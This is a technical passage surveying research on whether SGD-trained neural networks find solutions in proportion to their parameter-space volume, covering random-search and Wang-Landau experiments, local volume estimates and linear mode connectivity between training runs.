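The 913 shared labellings therefore mostly show that the two methods tend to misclassify the same images, at about the same rates. They are far from 913 separate confirmations that SGD matches the posterior. Mingard and colleagues compared the error rates directly and found a close match for the hardest images, which they say helps to explain the agreement on whole labellings.

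The match is still a real finding, because the definitions don't require SGD and random weights to make the same mistakes equally often. But some of the match may arise because a badly written digit is hard for any classifier. Comparing the error rates with those of a very different method, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, would show how much of the match is specific to SGD and the posterior. The tangent kernel is a partial control, and its poorer fit suggests that not every method would match this closely.

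Small differences in error rates also add up as the test set grows. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images consists of 100 groups like the one above, with independent errors. A typical labelling found by the first method would then be about 375 times as likely under that method as under the second. Its probability would be around 10⁻⁹⁸ under either, so the methods would still agree closely on a logarithmic scale. But agreement to within a factor of ten on 100 images does not imply agreement that close on a full test set or on every possible input.

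### Finite networks and replications

The posterior in these experiments belongs to an infinitely wide network, while SGD trained a finite one. The prior also included small random biases, but the trained networks started with biases of zero. A match with this Gaussian process therefore doesn't show what random weights in the finite network would do. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences when approximating the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling.

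In one experiment, they avoided the infinite-width approximation by using a network small enough for random draws. It had seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and the training set contained 32 of the 128 possible inputs. They drew random weights ten billion times and kept the draws that fitted the training set. How often each function appeared among these draws correlated with how often SGD found it, and the frequencies were similar in size, though SGD with cross-entropy loss roughly doubled the probability of the most likely functions. When a function already has a probability of 30%, doubling it changes the average error a lot. The target functions also had to be fairly simple, because random draws would almost never fit complex ones. Larger finite networks need more efficient forms of random search.

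In 2025, Mingard and colleagues again found close agreement between SGD and the posterior, this time on Boolean functions of seven inputs. Three of the four authors also co-wrote the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication. The mismatch that Hennick and De Baerdemacker found on the "moons" data shows that agreement with the posterior is not universal. It does not directly contradict the MNIST experiment, because they used a different task and a different approximation to the posterior.

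### Training as conditioning on success

A broader reading of these findings treats optimisation itself as a form of conditioning. In this model, starting from random weights and training them to an optimum has the same effect as drawing weights from the initialisation distribution and keeping only the draws that are already optimal:

p(w_end) = P(w | w is optimal).

If this were accurate, we could predict training outcomes from the initialisation distribution and the loss, without knowing anything about the optimiser, and good generalisation would have to come from the prior.

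This is a claim about weights, while Mingard and colleagues compared labels on 50 or 100 test inputs. The two-weight model f(x) = abx shows that the conditioning model can be exactly right about the function but wrong about the weights. Every solution has ab = 1 and computes the same function, so training and conditioning agree on the function. If a and b are initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, the imbalance a² − b² has variance 4 over many runs. Gradient flow leaves each run's imbalance unchanged, so the variance is still 4 after training. Among random draws that satisfy ab = 1 to within a tiny error, the variance is about 5.7.

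The conditioned prior can also mispredict which functions training finds. In the three-layer diagonal network discussed earlier, about 30% of runs end near a solution to which it gives almost no probability. Mingard and colleagues do not expect SGD to match the posterior for an arbitrary learner. Their explanation depends on a strong bias in the prior, so it does not justify treating optimisation in general as conditioning.

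In their later paper, from 2025, Mingard and colleagues also allow the optimiser a larger role than the conditioning model does. They write that their results do not rule out useful biases from SGD. They think SGD probably enables feature learning, which may help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias present at initialisation.

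## Random search and measurements of volume

Mingard and colleagues could draw random weights only for a tiny network, and used an infinite-width approximation for the rest. Other researchers have studied random solutions of larger finite networks, either by searching for them or by estimating how much parameter space they fill. These researchers disagree about whether random solutions generalise as well as the ones SGD finds.

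### Guess and Check on small image tasks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran Guess and Check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the network if it labelled all the training images correctly. Each task had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. The networks they kept generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD, and much better than linear models. Fitting the training images does not guarantee this, because LeNet can also fit them while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain the result.

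The tasks had to be tiny because random search needs so many draws. If a network labelled n images from two classes by tossing coins, it would get them all right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in 4.3 billion for 32 images. With ten classes, 30 images would take about 10³⁰ draws. Random networks don't behave exactly like coin tosses, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

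For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that need no gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, so gradients may not be essential for good generalisation. But both methods improve the weights step by step, so they do not sample solutions by volume. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

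Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with Guess and Check only among networks with similar training losses. In a ReLU network that already classifies its data correctly, larger weights reduce the loss without changing any label, so they normalised the weights of each layer before calculating the loss. Networks with lower losses generalised better, and most of the random solutions had relatively high losses, so without the grouping, they say, SGD would have done much better than Guess and Check.

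The grouped comparison tests whether SGD solutions generalise better than random solutions with the same loss. If SGD sampled solutions by volume, it would also have to reach each level of loss as often as random draws do. One could instead give more weight to random solutions with lower losses. *Deep lifts* (2026) does this in a theoretical analysis, using a Boltzmann distribution over solutions as a more realistic model of training than a uniform draw.

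### The effect of initialisation

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that Chiang and colleagues made SGD look worse than it is by starting it from weights that were too large. Peleg and Hein used SGD and Guess and Check to produce 2,000 LeNets each that distinguished 0s from 7s in 16 training images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With standard initialisations, which use smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

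The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check because these networks have no bias terms. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the predicted labels don't change. But the scale matters a great deal for SGD. In a layer with 400 inputs, uniform weights between −1 and 1 have about eight times the spread of the standard initial weights, and these factors multiply across layers. Each example's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. This factor is 0.27 when s is 1 but about 2 × 10⁻²² when s is 50. A network with huge scores therefore almost stops learning once it has fitted the data, even if its decision boundary lies close to the training images.

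Changing the scale of the weights leaves the posterior over functions the same but changes SGD's average accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, so SGD must depart from exact volume-weighted sampling at one scale or both.

Peleg and Hein found that networks trained by SGD generalised better than random solutions with similar normalised losses. They compared the networks after a single epoch of SGD to test whether SGD's advantage came just from continuing to train after fitting the data, which moves the decision boundary away from the training images.

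They also started SGD from solutions that Guess and Check had found. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, and the final networks were much like those trained from ordinary random weights. If SGD preserved the volume-weighted distribution, average test accuracy would have stayed the same. It would also have stayed the same if training had stopped as soon as the networks fit the data, as it did in most of Mingard and colleagues' runs. The stopping rule can therefore affect the comparison, though not always in the same direction. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, training for 64 extra epochs brought Adam closer to the posterior.

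### Width, depth and the choice of loss

Chiang and colleagues also reported that random solutions generalise better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how the earlier study normalised the loss, dividing a network's output by the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). For example, a layer that passes k signals through unchanged never amplifies its input, but its Frobenius norm is √k. With three such layers, normalisation divides the output by 8 if k = 4 and by 1,000 if k = 100. Networks of different widths can therefore have the same normalised loss even though their outputs respond very differently to changes in the input.

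Peleg and Hein instead divided each network's output by its steepest slope with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images. Among networks with similar losses by this measure, wider random solutions generalised worse. To avoid relying on either measure, they also compared average test accuracy across all solutions, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet. Accuracy improved with width for SGD, but both the accuracy of Guess and Check and the probability that a random draw fits the data stayed about the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

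Adding layers made Guess and Check worse, and it made SGD worse or barely changed it. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Because the two methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. Alexander and colleagues proved that depth has the opposite effect on random solutions in matrix factorisation, so whether depth helps seems to depend on the task. Peleg and Hein suspect that with more data, depth would help Guess and Check too, but testing this would have taken too much computation.

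### Counting solutions with the Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, can measure much rarer solutions than Guess and Check can find. It estimates the density of states g(A, Q), the amount of parameter space with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If A is 100%, the value of Q with the highest density is the most likely test accuracy of a random solution.

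A row of 100 coins shows why this needs a special method. It has about 10²⁹ arrangements with 50 heads but only one with 100 heads, so if we keep turning over coins at random, we will almost never see 100 heads. We would see every number of heads equally often, including 100, if we accepted or rejected moves so that we visited each arrangement in inverse proportion to the number of arrangements with the same number of heads. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates these numbers as it runs, so we don't need to know them in advance.

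For a network whose weights are all +1 or −1, it works as follows:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the flip with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g by f for the current pair of accuracies and add one to its count of visits.
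5. When the least-visited pair has at least 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts and replace f with its square root. Repeat until f is very close to 1.

At first, the walk mostly visits accuracies that many weight settings share. Each visit to an accuracy raises the estimate of g for it, which makes the walk less likely to return. The visits even out when the estimates are proportional to the true values of g. The smaller values of f then refine the estimates.

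*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), an early application to generalisation, studied a small network that classified points on spirals. Among weight settings that fitted all the training data, the most common ones had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied a related method to larger networks with up to a million continuous weights. They treated each weight as a particle on a line and explored the parameter space with molecular dynamics, a method for simulating moving particles. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume. They report that, at low training loss, the high-entropy solutions generally performed better on test data than those from SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it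 disappeared once the network was wide enough.

This supports the view that most low-loss solutions generalise well, but it is evidence against the idea that SGD samples solutions in proportion to their volume. If it did, it would generalise as well as the typical solutions, not worse.

A related paper, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger advantage in networks that grok. It compares these networks to a liquid that cools too quickly and becomes glass. On this account, gradient-based training reduces the loss so fast that the weights get stuck in solutions that generalise badly.

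High-entropy solutions can also differ from trained ones when both generalise well. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had learned modular arithmetic and made them memorise new, noisy data. Afterwards, the high-entropy networks still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, compared with about 75% for networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

### How the gap changes with more data

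Pakman and colleagues noticed that the studies with conflicting results used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used far more. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on image classifiers with ten classes and 30, 300 or 600 training images.

Their base network had 75,958 weights, each +1 or −1, in one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. They also tested a deeper network and one with twice as many hidden units. To make the calculation feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a range of ten percentage points. They ran several random walks over overlapping parts of this range and swapped networks between walks in the overlaps. Even so, the longest calculation took 645 hours.

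For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect. This method stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign when computing the output, so gradients can change the weights gradually. They used the Adam optimiser, both with small batches and with the full training set at every step. The base network had the following test accuracies on MNIST:

| Training images | Random solutions | SGD | Full-batch descent |
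|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

As the training set grew, the gap between SGD and random solutions fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7, and random solutions became more alike in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow.

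The gap between SGD and random solutions did not shrink steadily in every case. Between 300 and 600 images, it grew in three of the six combinations of network and dataset across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It rose from 6.5 to 7.1 points for the deeper network on MNIST, and from 7.3 to 8.4 for the base network on Fashion-MNIST. These increases are small compared with the uncertainties in SGD's accuracy, which were between 2.5 and 7 points in those cases.

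Whether the gap shrinks also depends on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. On MNIST, the base network's random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, although it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap on MNIST therefore shrinks partly because every method makes fewer errors with more data.

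Full-batch descent and SGD both beat random solutions every time. Full-batch descent also beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise from small batches cannot explain the advantage over random solutions in these experiments. The gap generally narrows, but none of the results reproduces the advantage that Yang and colleagues found for high-entropy solutions.

The amount of data may explain the conflict between the earlier studies, but Yang and colleagues also used continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues used binary ones. In the binary perceptron, practical algorithms find rare clusters of solutions and miss the isolated solutions that make up the majority. Something similar may happen in larger binary networks, which could give SGD an advantage that it would lose with continuous weights. Pakman and colleagues say that their networks are not a direct model of large-scale training.

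### The volume around one trained network

For larger networks, researchers have measured the parameter space around individual trained networks instead of counting all solutions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to compare ordinary networks with ones they had deliberately trained to generalise badly.

Huang and colleagues produced the bad networks by "poisoning" the loss, so that it rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images as well as correct answers on the training set. A network with enough weights can do both. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the ordinary network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. On a simpler task, they found bad solutions close to every point they checked along the path of an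 ordinary SGD run, so distance doesn't explain why SGD avoids them.

To measure the volume around a network, they moved away from it in a random direction u until the loss passed a threshold, and recorded the distance r(u). In n dimensions, the volume is

V = V_ball × average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions,

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1. This covers every point that can be reached in a straight line from the network without the loss passing the threshold. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. It leaves out any low-loss points that can only be reached by going around a corner.

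Huang and colleagues used 3,000 random directions to estimate that the volumes around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around bad ones. Small differences in radius can produce differences in volume of this size. With 270,000 weights, about as many as in the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10, a 9% larger radius gives a volume about 10^10,000 times as large.

### Why the simple estimate is far too low

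The average of r(u)ⁿ depends almost entirely on rare directions that a random sample will miss. Suppose the low-loss region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. A random direction has about equal components along the short and long axes, and the short axes typically limit the distance to the edge to about 1.41. Raising that distance to the power of 1,000 gives about 10¹⁴⁸. Even the largest value of r(u)ⁿ among 1,000 samples would usually be close to 10¹⁸⁰, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 10³⁰⁰.

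In theory, the estimate is correct on average, because an extremely rare direction would give an enormous value. Scherlis and Belrose point out that an estimate with this property has at most a 1/k chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k. In practice, the estimate is therefore a lower bound, and when two valid methods disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

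They improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. If we knew the axes and radii of the ellipsoid in the example, a single sample would give its exact volume. For real networks, they use the squared gradients that Adam records during training to estimate which directions are flat.

They also measure volume under the initialisation distribution, since ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if one pixel is always blank, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the output. Finally, they define the region by behaviour instead of loss. It includes networks whose output probabilities stay close to those of the trained network, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01. The local volume is the prior probability of this region.

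Local volume can leave out some of a function's prior probability, because other parts of parameter space can contain networks that compute the same function. For example, reordering 1,000 hidden units gives about 10²⁵⁶⁸ copies of a network if the units all differ. This factor cancels when we compare two such networks with the same architecture, but the number of other regions that contain equivalent networks may not.

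### Measurements on poisoned networks and Pythia

Scherlis and Belrose tested their method on ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned version ended with a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, with or without the improved sampling. They could detect the difference without the poisoned images, using held-out images or even the clean training images.

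The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the held-out images and on the poisoned images diverged strongly from each other. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning initially slowed learning, and that the volume fell later as the network overfitted.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random weights would land in the local volume with probability

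1 / 10^360,000,000.

This is about 12 factors of ten per weight. The true probability could be much higher, because the estimate is a lower bound. The volume fell quickly at the start of training, then declined smoothly as the model learned.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold that defines the region. For small thresholds, the volume changed as if behaviour diverged steadily in every direction, with no unusually flat directions. Studies of the local learning coefficient, by contrast, do find degenerate directions. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the difference either to their use of behaviour instead of training loss, or to the initialisation distribution, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute to the volume.

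The results on poisoned networks fit the volume hypothesis, but they are limited evidence for it. A poisoned network must give particular wrong answers as well as the correct training labels, so we would expect fewer weight settings to qualify even if volume had no influence on SGD. The poisoned solutions also come from training on a different loss, so we cannot tell from their volumes how often ordinary SGD reaches them. A useful control is to add examples with correct labels instead of wrong ones.

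### Sharp solutions that generalise

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, ran this control by training networks on different amounts of data and then measuring all the volumes using the loss on a small part of the data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is one of the solutions SGD could in principle find with only those 60.

In the loss landscape of the small dataset, the networks trained on more data had much smaller volumes but generalised far better. On MNIST, one type of network had a test accuracy of 97.7% when trained on all the images and 67.5% when trained on 60. A larger volume therefore does not always mean better generalisation. Fan and colleagues suggest that SGD misses the better solutions when data are scarce because they fill too little of the parameter space. With more data, the large volumes around poor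 solutions shrink faster, until volumes that were relatively small become the largest.

They also found that adding wrongly labelled images reduced the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. The number of examples fitted therefore doesn't fully explain why poisoned networks have smaller volumes. One possible explanation is that wrong labels require a more complex function.

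On four image datasets, the volume around the network that training found was always larger than the volumes around networks trained on more data. This did not always hold for classifying points on a spiral or for modular arithmetic, once the training set was large enough. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together fill more space than one large region. For example, if one region had a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰ others had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁵ each, the small regions would have a combined probability of 10⁻⁹⁵. Volume-weighted sampling would then choose one of them about 100,000 times as often as the large one. Fan and colleagues did not count the regions, so this explanation remains untested.

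Fan and colleagues also found that the volume shrank steadily as a network grokked modular arithmetic, even while its test accuracy was still flat. Cullen and colleagues found that the local learning coefficient fell as their networks generalised, which indicates a more degenerate solution. Both findings can be correct, because the coefficient describes how quickly volume shrinks as the loss threshold approaches zero, while Fan and colleagues measured volume at a fixed threshold.

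They used the simple star-domain estimate, adjusted for the scale of the weights. They argue that its errors do not matter when the volumes differ enough. This is reasonable if the regions have similar shapes. But the estimate is only a lower bound, and if one region is much more elongated than another, it misses more of that region's volume and could make the larger region appear smaller.

### Separating volume from the effect of training

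To predict which of two outcomes is more likely, we need to know how training changes the odds that volume alone would give. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space with low training loss, such as solutions that generalise well and solutions that generalise badly. Let V(A) be the prior probability of A, and P(A) the probability that a training run ends there. Define

R(A) = P(A) / V(A).

This is the average density of finished runs in A, relative to the initialisation distribution. If R(A) is 100, training ends in A 100 times as often as a random draw would land there. Since P(A) = V(A) R(A), and the same holds for B, dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives

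log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [R(A) / R(B)].

The left side is the log odds between the two outcomes. Scherlis and Belrose call the terms on the right the volume ratio and the density ratio. Before training, R is 1 everywhere, so the density ratio term is zero. If training preserves the relative odds of A and B, the term is still zero at the end.

Suppose V(A) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and V(B) is 10⁻¹⁰²⁰, but 10% of runs end in A and 90% in B. In base-10 logarithms, the volume term is +20 and the log odds of A over B are about −0.95, so the density term must be about −21. A prediction based on volume alone would have wrongly favored A by a factor of 10²⁰.

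The local-volume studies measure only the volume term, and for large networks only part of it, because they examine the region around one trained network rather than every region with the same behaviour. Nobody has measured the density term directly for a network of realistic size. We can calculate it only if we know both the volumes and how often training reaches each outcome. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would give P(A) without an enormous number of training runs.

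In smaller experiments, Mingard and colleagues found that the probabilities of the most frequent labellings of 100 MNIST images under SGD and under the approximate posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. When two such labellings are compared, the density term is therefore usually no more than about 2 in base-10 logarithms.

The binary networks give a different result. With 600 MNIST images, random solutions of the base network have a test accuracy close to 75.0%, and solutions quickly become rarer on either side. Full-batch descent reached 88.5%, with an uncertainty of half a point. If A is the set of solutions near 88.5% and B the set near 75.0%, the volume term strongly favours B, but training ends in A. The density term must therefore be opposite in sign to the volume term and larger in magnitude.

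### What "volume hypothesis" means

Researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for several claims that can be true or false independently:

- Most of the parameter space that fits the training data generalises well. Pakman and colleagues define the hypothesis in roughly this way. Random solutions alone are enough to test it.
- Training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose call this the strong volume hypothesis.
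- Training ends in each low-loss region in proportion to its prior volume, though it may favour some points within a region. This is the weaker claim that Scherlis and Belrose defend.
- For a particular pair of outcomes, the volume term is larger than the density term. This allows SGD to have a considerable bias of its own.
- Gradient descent tends to find solutions with large volumes around them. Fan and colleagues use the name for this claim, and treat the link between flatness and generalisation as a separate assumption.

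The high-entropy advantage supports the claim that most solutions generalise well but conflicts with the claim that training samples from the posterior. SGD could sample solutions in proportion to their volume even if most solutions generalised badly, in which case SGD would generalise badly too.

Pakman and colleagues add that volume cannot fully explain generalisation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the rule behind the new examples as well as on the training set. Suppose two rules give the same labels on every training image but opposite labels on all others. The same weight settings fit the training data under both rules, and their volumes are the same, but every solution that does well on new images under one rule does badly under the other. In their view, large volumes help because they belong to simple functions, and the rules behind real data are often simple too.

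## Whether repeated training runs reach the same solution

Volume measures how much parameter space a solution fills. Training the same network several times with different seeds and comparing the results is a more direct way to find out whether training has one outcome or many. Two runs can agree in their weights, in how they compute their answers, or only in the answers themselves. Agreement in one does not guarantee agreement in the others.

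### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Networks trained from different random weights usually end far apart in weight space. To see whether they lie in the same low-loss region, researchers measure the loss along a path between them. The simplest path is the straight line

w(t) = (1 − t) w_A + t w_B,

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two trained networks and t rises from 0 to 1. If both networks have the same loss, the barrier is the amount by which the highest loss on the line exceeds it. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero.

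The barrier between ordinary trained networks is very high. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90%, no better than guessing among the ten classes. The worst error on the line was 80% for a ResNet with 158 layers and 66% for a wider ResNet with 28 layers.

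Garipov and colleagues needed only a single bend in the path to avoid the barrier. They placed the bend between the two trained networks and joined it to each by a straight line. At each step, they calculated the gradient of the loss at a random position on the path and used it to move the bend. Along the finished path, the training loss and test error were nearly constant. Many such paths exist. Two bends trained with different seeds lay 29.6 units apart, while the networks at the ends were 50 units apart.

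Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found similar paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They represented a path as a chain of points and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, until the chain followed a low-loss route. They connected ten trained networks for each architecture. For a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.0005 at the ends of the path to 0.0026 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. For their smallest network, the loss rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and the error from 21.4% to 23.6%. These figures are upper limits, since a lower path may exist.

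Draxler and colleagues conclude that the solutions are best seen as one connected set rather than the bottoms of separate valleys. This fits the theorem that adding a spare unit to each layer connects isolated solutions. But the networks in this set make different errors. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, at most 70% of the images that one network misclassified were also misclassified by another. If two networks each misclassify 490 of 10,000 images and share 70% of those errors, exactly one of them is wrong on about 290 images.

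Predictions also change along the path. Garipov and colleagues averaged the outputs of the network at one end with those of a network further along. Such an average is more accurate than its members only if they make different mistakes. When the second network was 40% of the way along, the average was already as accurate as an average of the two ends. A training run that drifted along such a path would therefore change its predictions without losing accuracy.

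### Matching hidden units

The loss barrier on the straight line between two networks' weights can be high even when the networks compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), computes |x| by adding their outputs. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

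Standard initialisations make every ordering of the hidden units equally likely, and gradient descent treats all orderings alike, so two independent runs that learned identical features would almost never store them in the same order. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, if a network is wide enough, one can reorder the units of most SGD solutions so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Most runs would then end in the same low-loss region, apart from the order of their units.

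The first barrier measurements used five pairs of networks for each setting, without reordering their units. On the training data, the barrier was 0.017 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, and 0.49 for the same network on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 it was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, close to the error rates of guessing among ten and a hundred classes. Adding layers raised the barrier. In shallow networks, the barrier rose with width until the network was about large enough to fit the data, then fell.

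Entezari and colleagues could not search every ordering of a network's units, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They took one trained network, shuffled its units at random and measured the barriers between the shuffled copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, these barriers resembled those between independent runs, as they should if runs differ only in the order of their units. This is weak evidence for deep networks, because the midpoint between two shuffled copies does little better than guessing, and so does the midpoint between two independent runs. The barriers would therefore match even if the runs had learned different features. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, before any training.

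Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed fast ways to look for a good ordering, building on earlier methods for matching units. Their main algorithm compares weights and never uses the data:

1. Pick a hidden layer. For every pair of units, one from network A and one from network B, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products. Similar units get high scores.
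2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Standard algorithms solve this "assignment problem" quickly.
3. Reorder B's units accordingly, along with the weights that connect them to the neighbouring layers.
4. Repeat for the other layers, since each reordering changes the scores next door, until no pairing changes.

The algorithm may not find the best overall ordering, because doing so is computationally intractable for networks with several hidden layers. It takes between seconds and a few minutes to run.

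After matching, the barrier vanished for networks trained on MNIST and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained for the same ResNets at ordinary width. On ImageNet, matching removed 67% of the barrier. A remaining barrier does not refute the conjecture, since the algorithm does not try every ordering and may miss a better one. However, Ainsworth and colleagues doubt that reordering is the whole explanation for narrow networks.

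They also constructed solutions by hand, rather than with SGD, and no ordering removes the barrier between these. Linear connectivity therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, as it did in the spherical perceptron that Annesi and colleagues studied.

### Where a barrier remains

Part of the barrier that remains after matching arises because averaging two networks reduces the variance of their activations. If two matched units have activations of equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, their average has only 80% of that variance. If the same loss occurred at every layer, about 11% of the variance would remain after ten layers. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects for this by rescaling the activations of the averaged network, which cut the error barrier of a matched ResNet-18 from 16% to 1.5%. A rescaled network no longer lies exactly on the straight line between the two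 networks, so this result is stronger evidence about whether they learned compatible features than about the shape of the loss surface.

*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), by contrast, reports that convolutional networks keep a notable barrier even after matching, and that SGD with a large learning rate seems to reach a genuinely diverse set of solutions. Theory also gives no reason to expect the barrier to shrink steadily with width. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network. They find that as the student network gets wider, the barrier after matching falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as "double descent".

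Most of the evidence also concerns two networks at a time. Even if one ordering of B removes the barrier between A and B, and one ordering of C removes the barrier between A and C, the reordered B and C may still have a barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier work supports only this pairwise claim, not the stronger claim that a single ordering of each network connects it with all the others. In its experiments with three networks, the barriers shrank as width grew, so the stronger claim may hold for very wide networks.

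In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reordering is not enough because the weights can also change in other ways without changing the function. An attention layer computes its attention pattern using the product of two weight matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Between layers, a transformer normalises its internal vectors by their length. Rotating all these vectors preserves their lengths, so the function stays the same if the weights applied to them undo the rotation.

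Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used these extra symmetries to match small transformers. They trained image classifiers with four seeds and two GPT-2-style language models, each with six layers. Their best method starts from a match based on weights, then uses gradient descent to reduce the loss near the middle of the line. It gave these barriers:

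| Matching method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Based on weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only between layers | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier of 0.41 for the language models means that the worst network on the line gives the correct next word, in the geometric average, about two thirds of the probability that the trained networks give it. Without matching, it gives about 1/77 of that probability. The conjecture therefore looks close to true for these small image transformers if we allow the wider set of symmetries. For language models, the evidence is a single pair of networks that still has a small barrier after matching.

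### Why a low barrier does not mean the same function

In linear regression, two solutions can have a zero barrier between them and still make different predictions. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2) and y = 5, the weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit, and so does every point on the straight line between them, so the barrier is zero. But on the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5. Every pair of solutions in this model has linear mode connectivity, although no two compute the same function.

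The barrier depends only on the loss, which is measured on a particular set of inputs. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where real inputs vary in fewer ways than the network could detect. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the data, a unit that reads the left pixel and a unit that reads the right one behave identically on every image in the dataset, but they respond differently to an image in which the pixels differ. Two networks that differ in this way will appear to match in any test on ordinary data.

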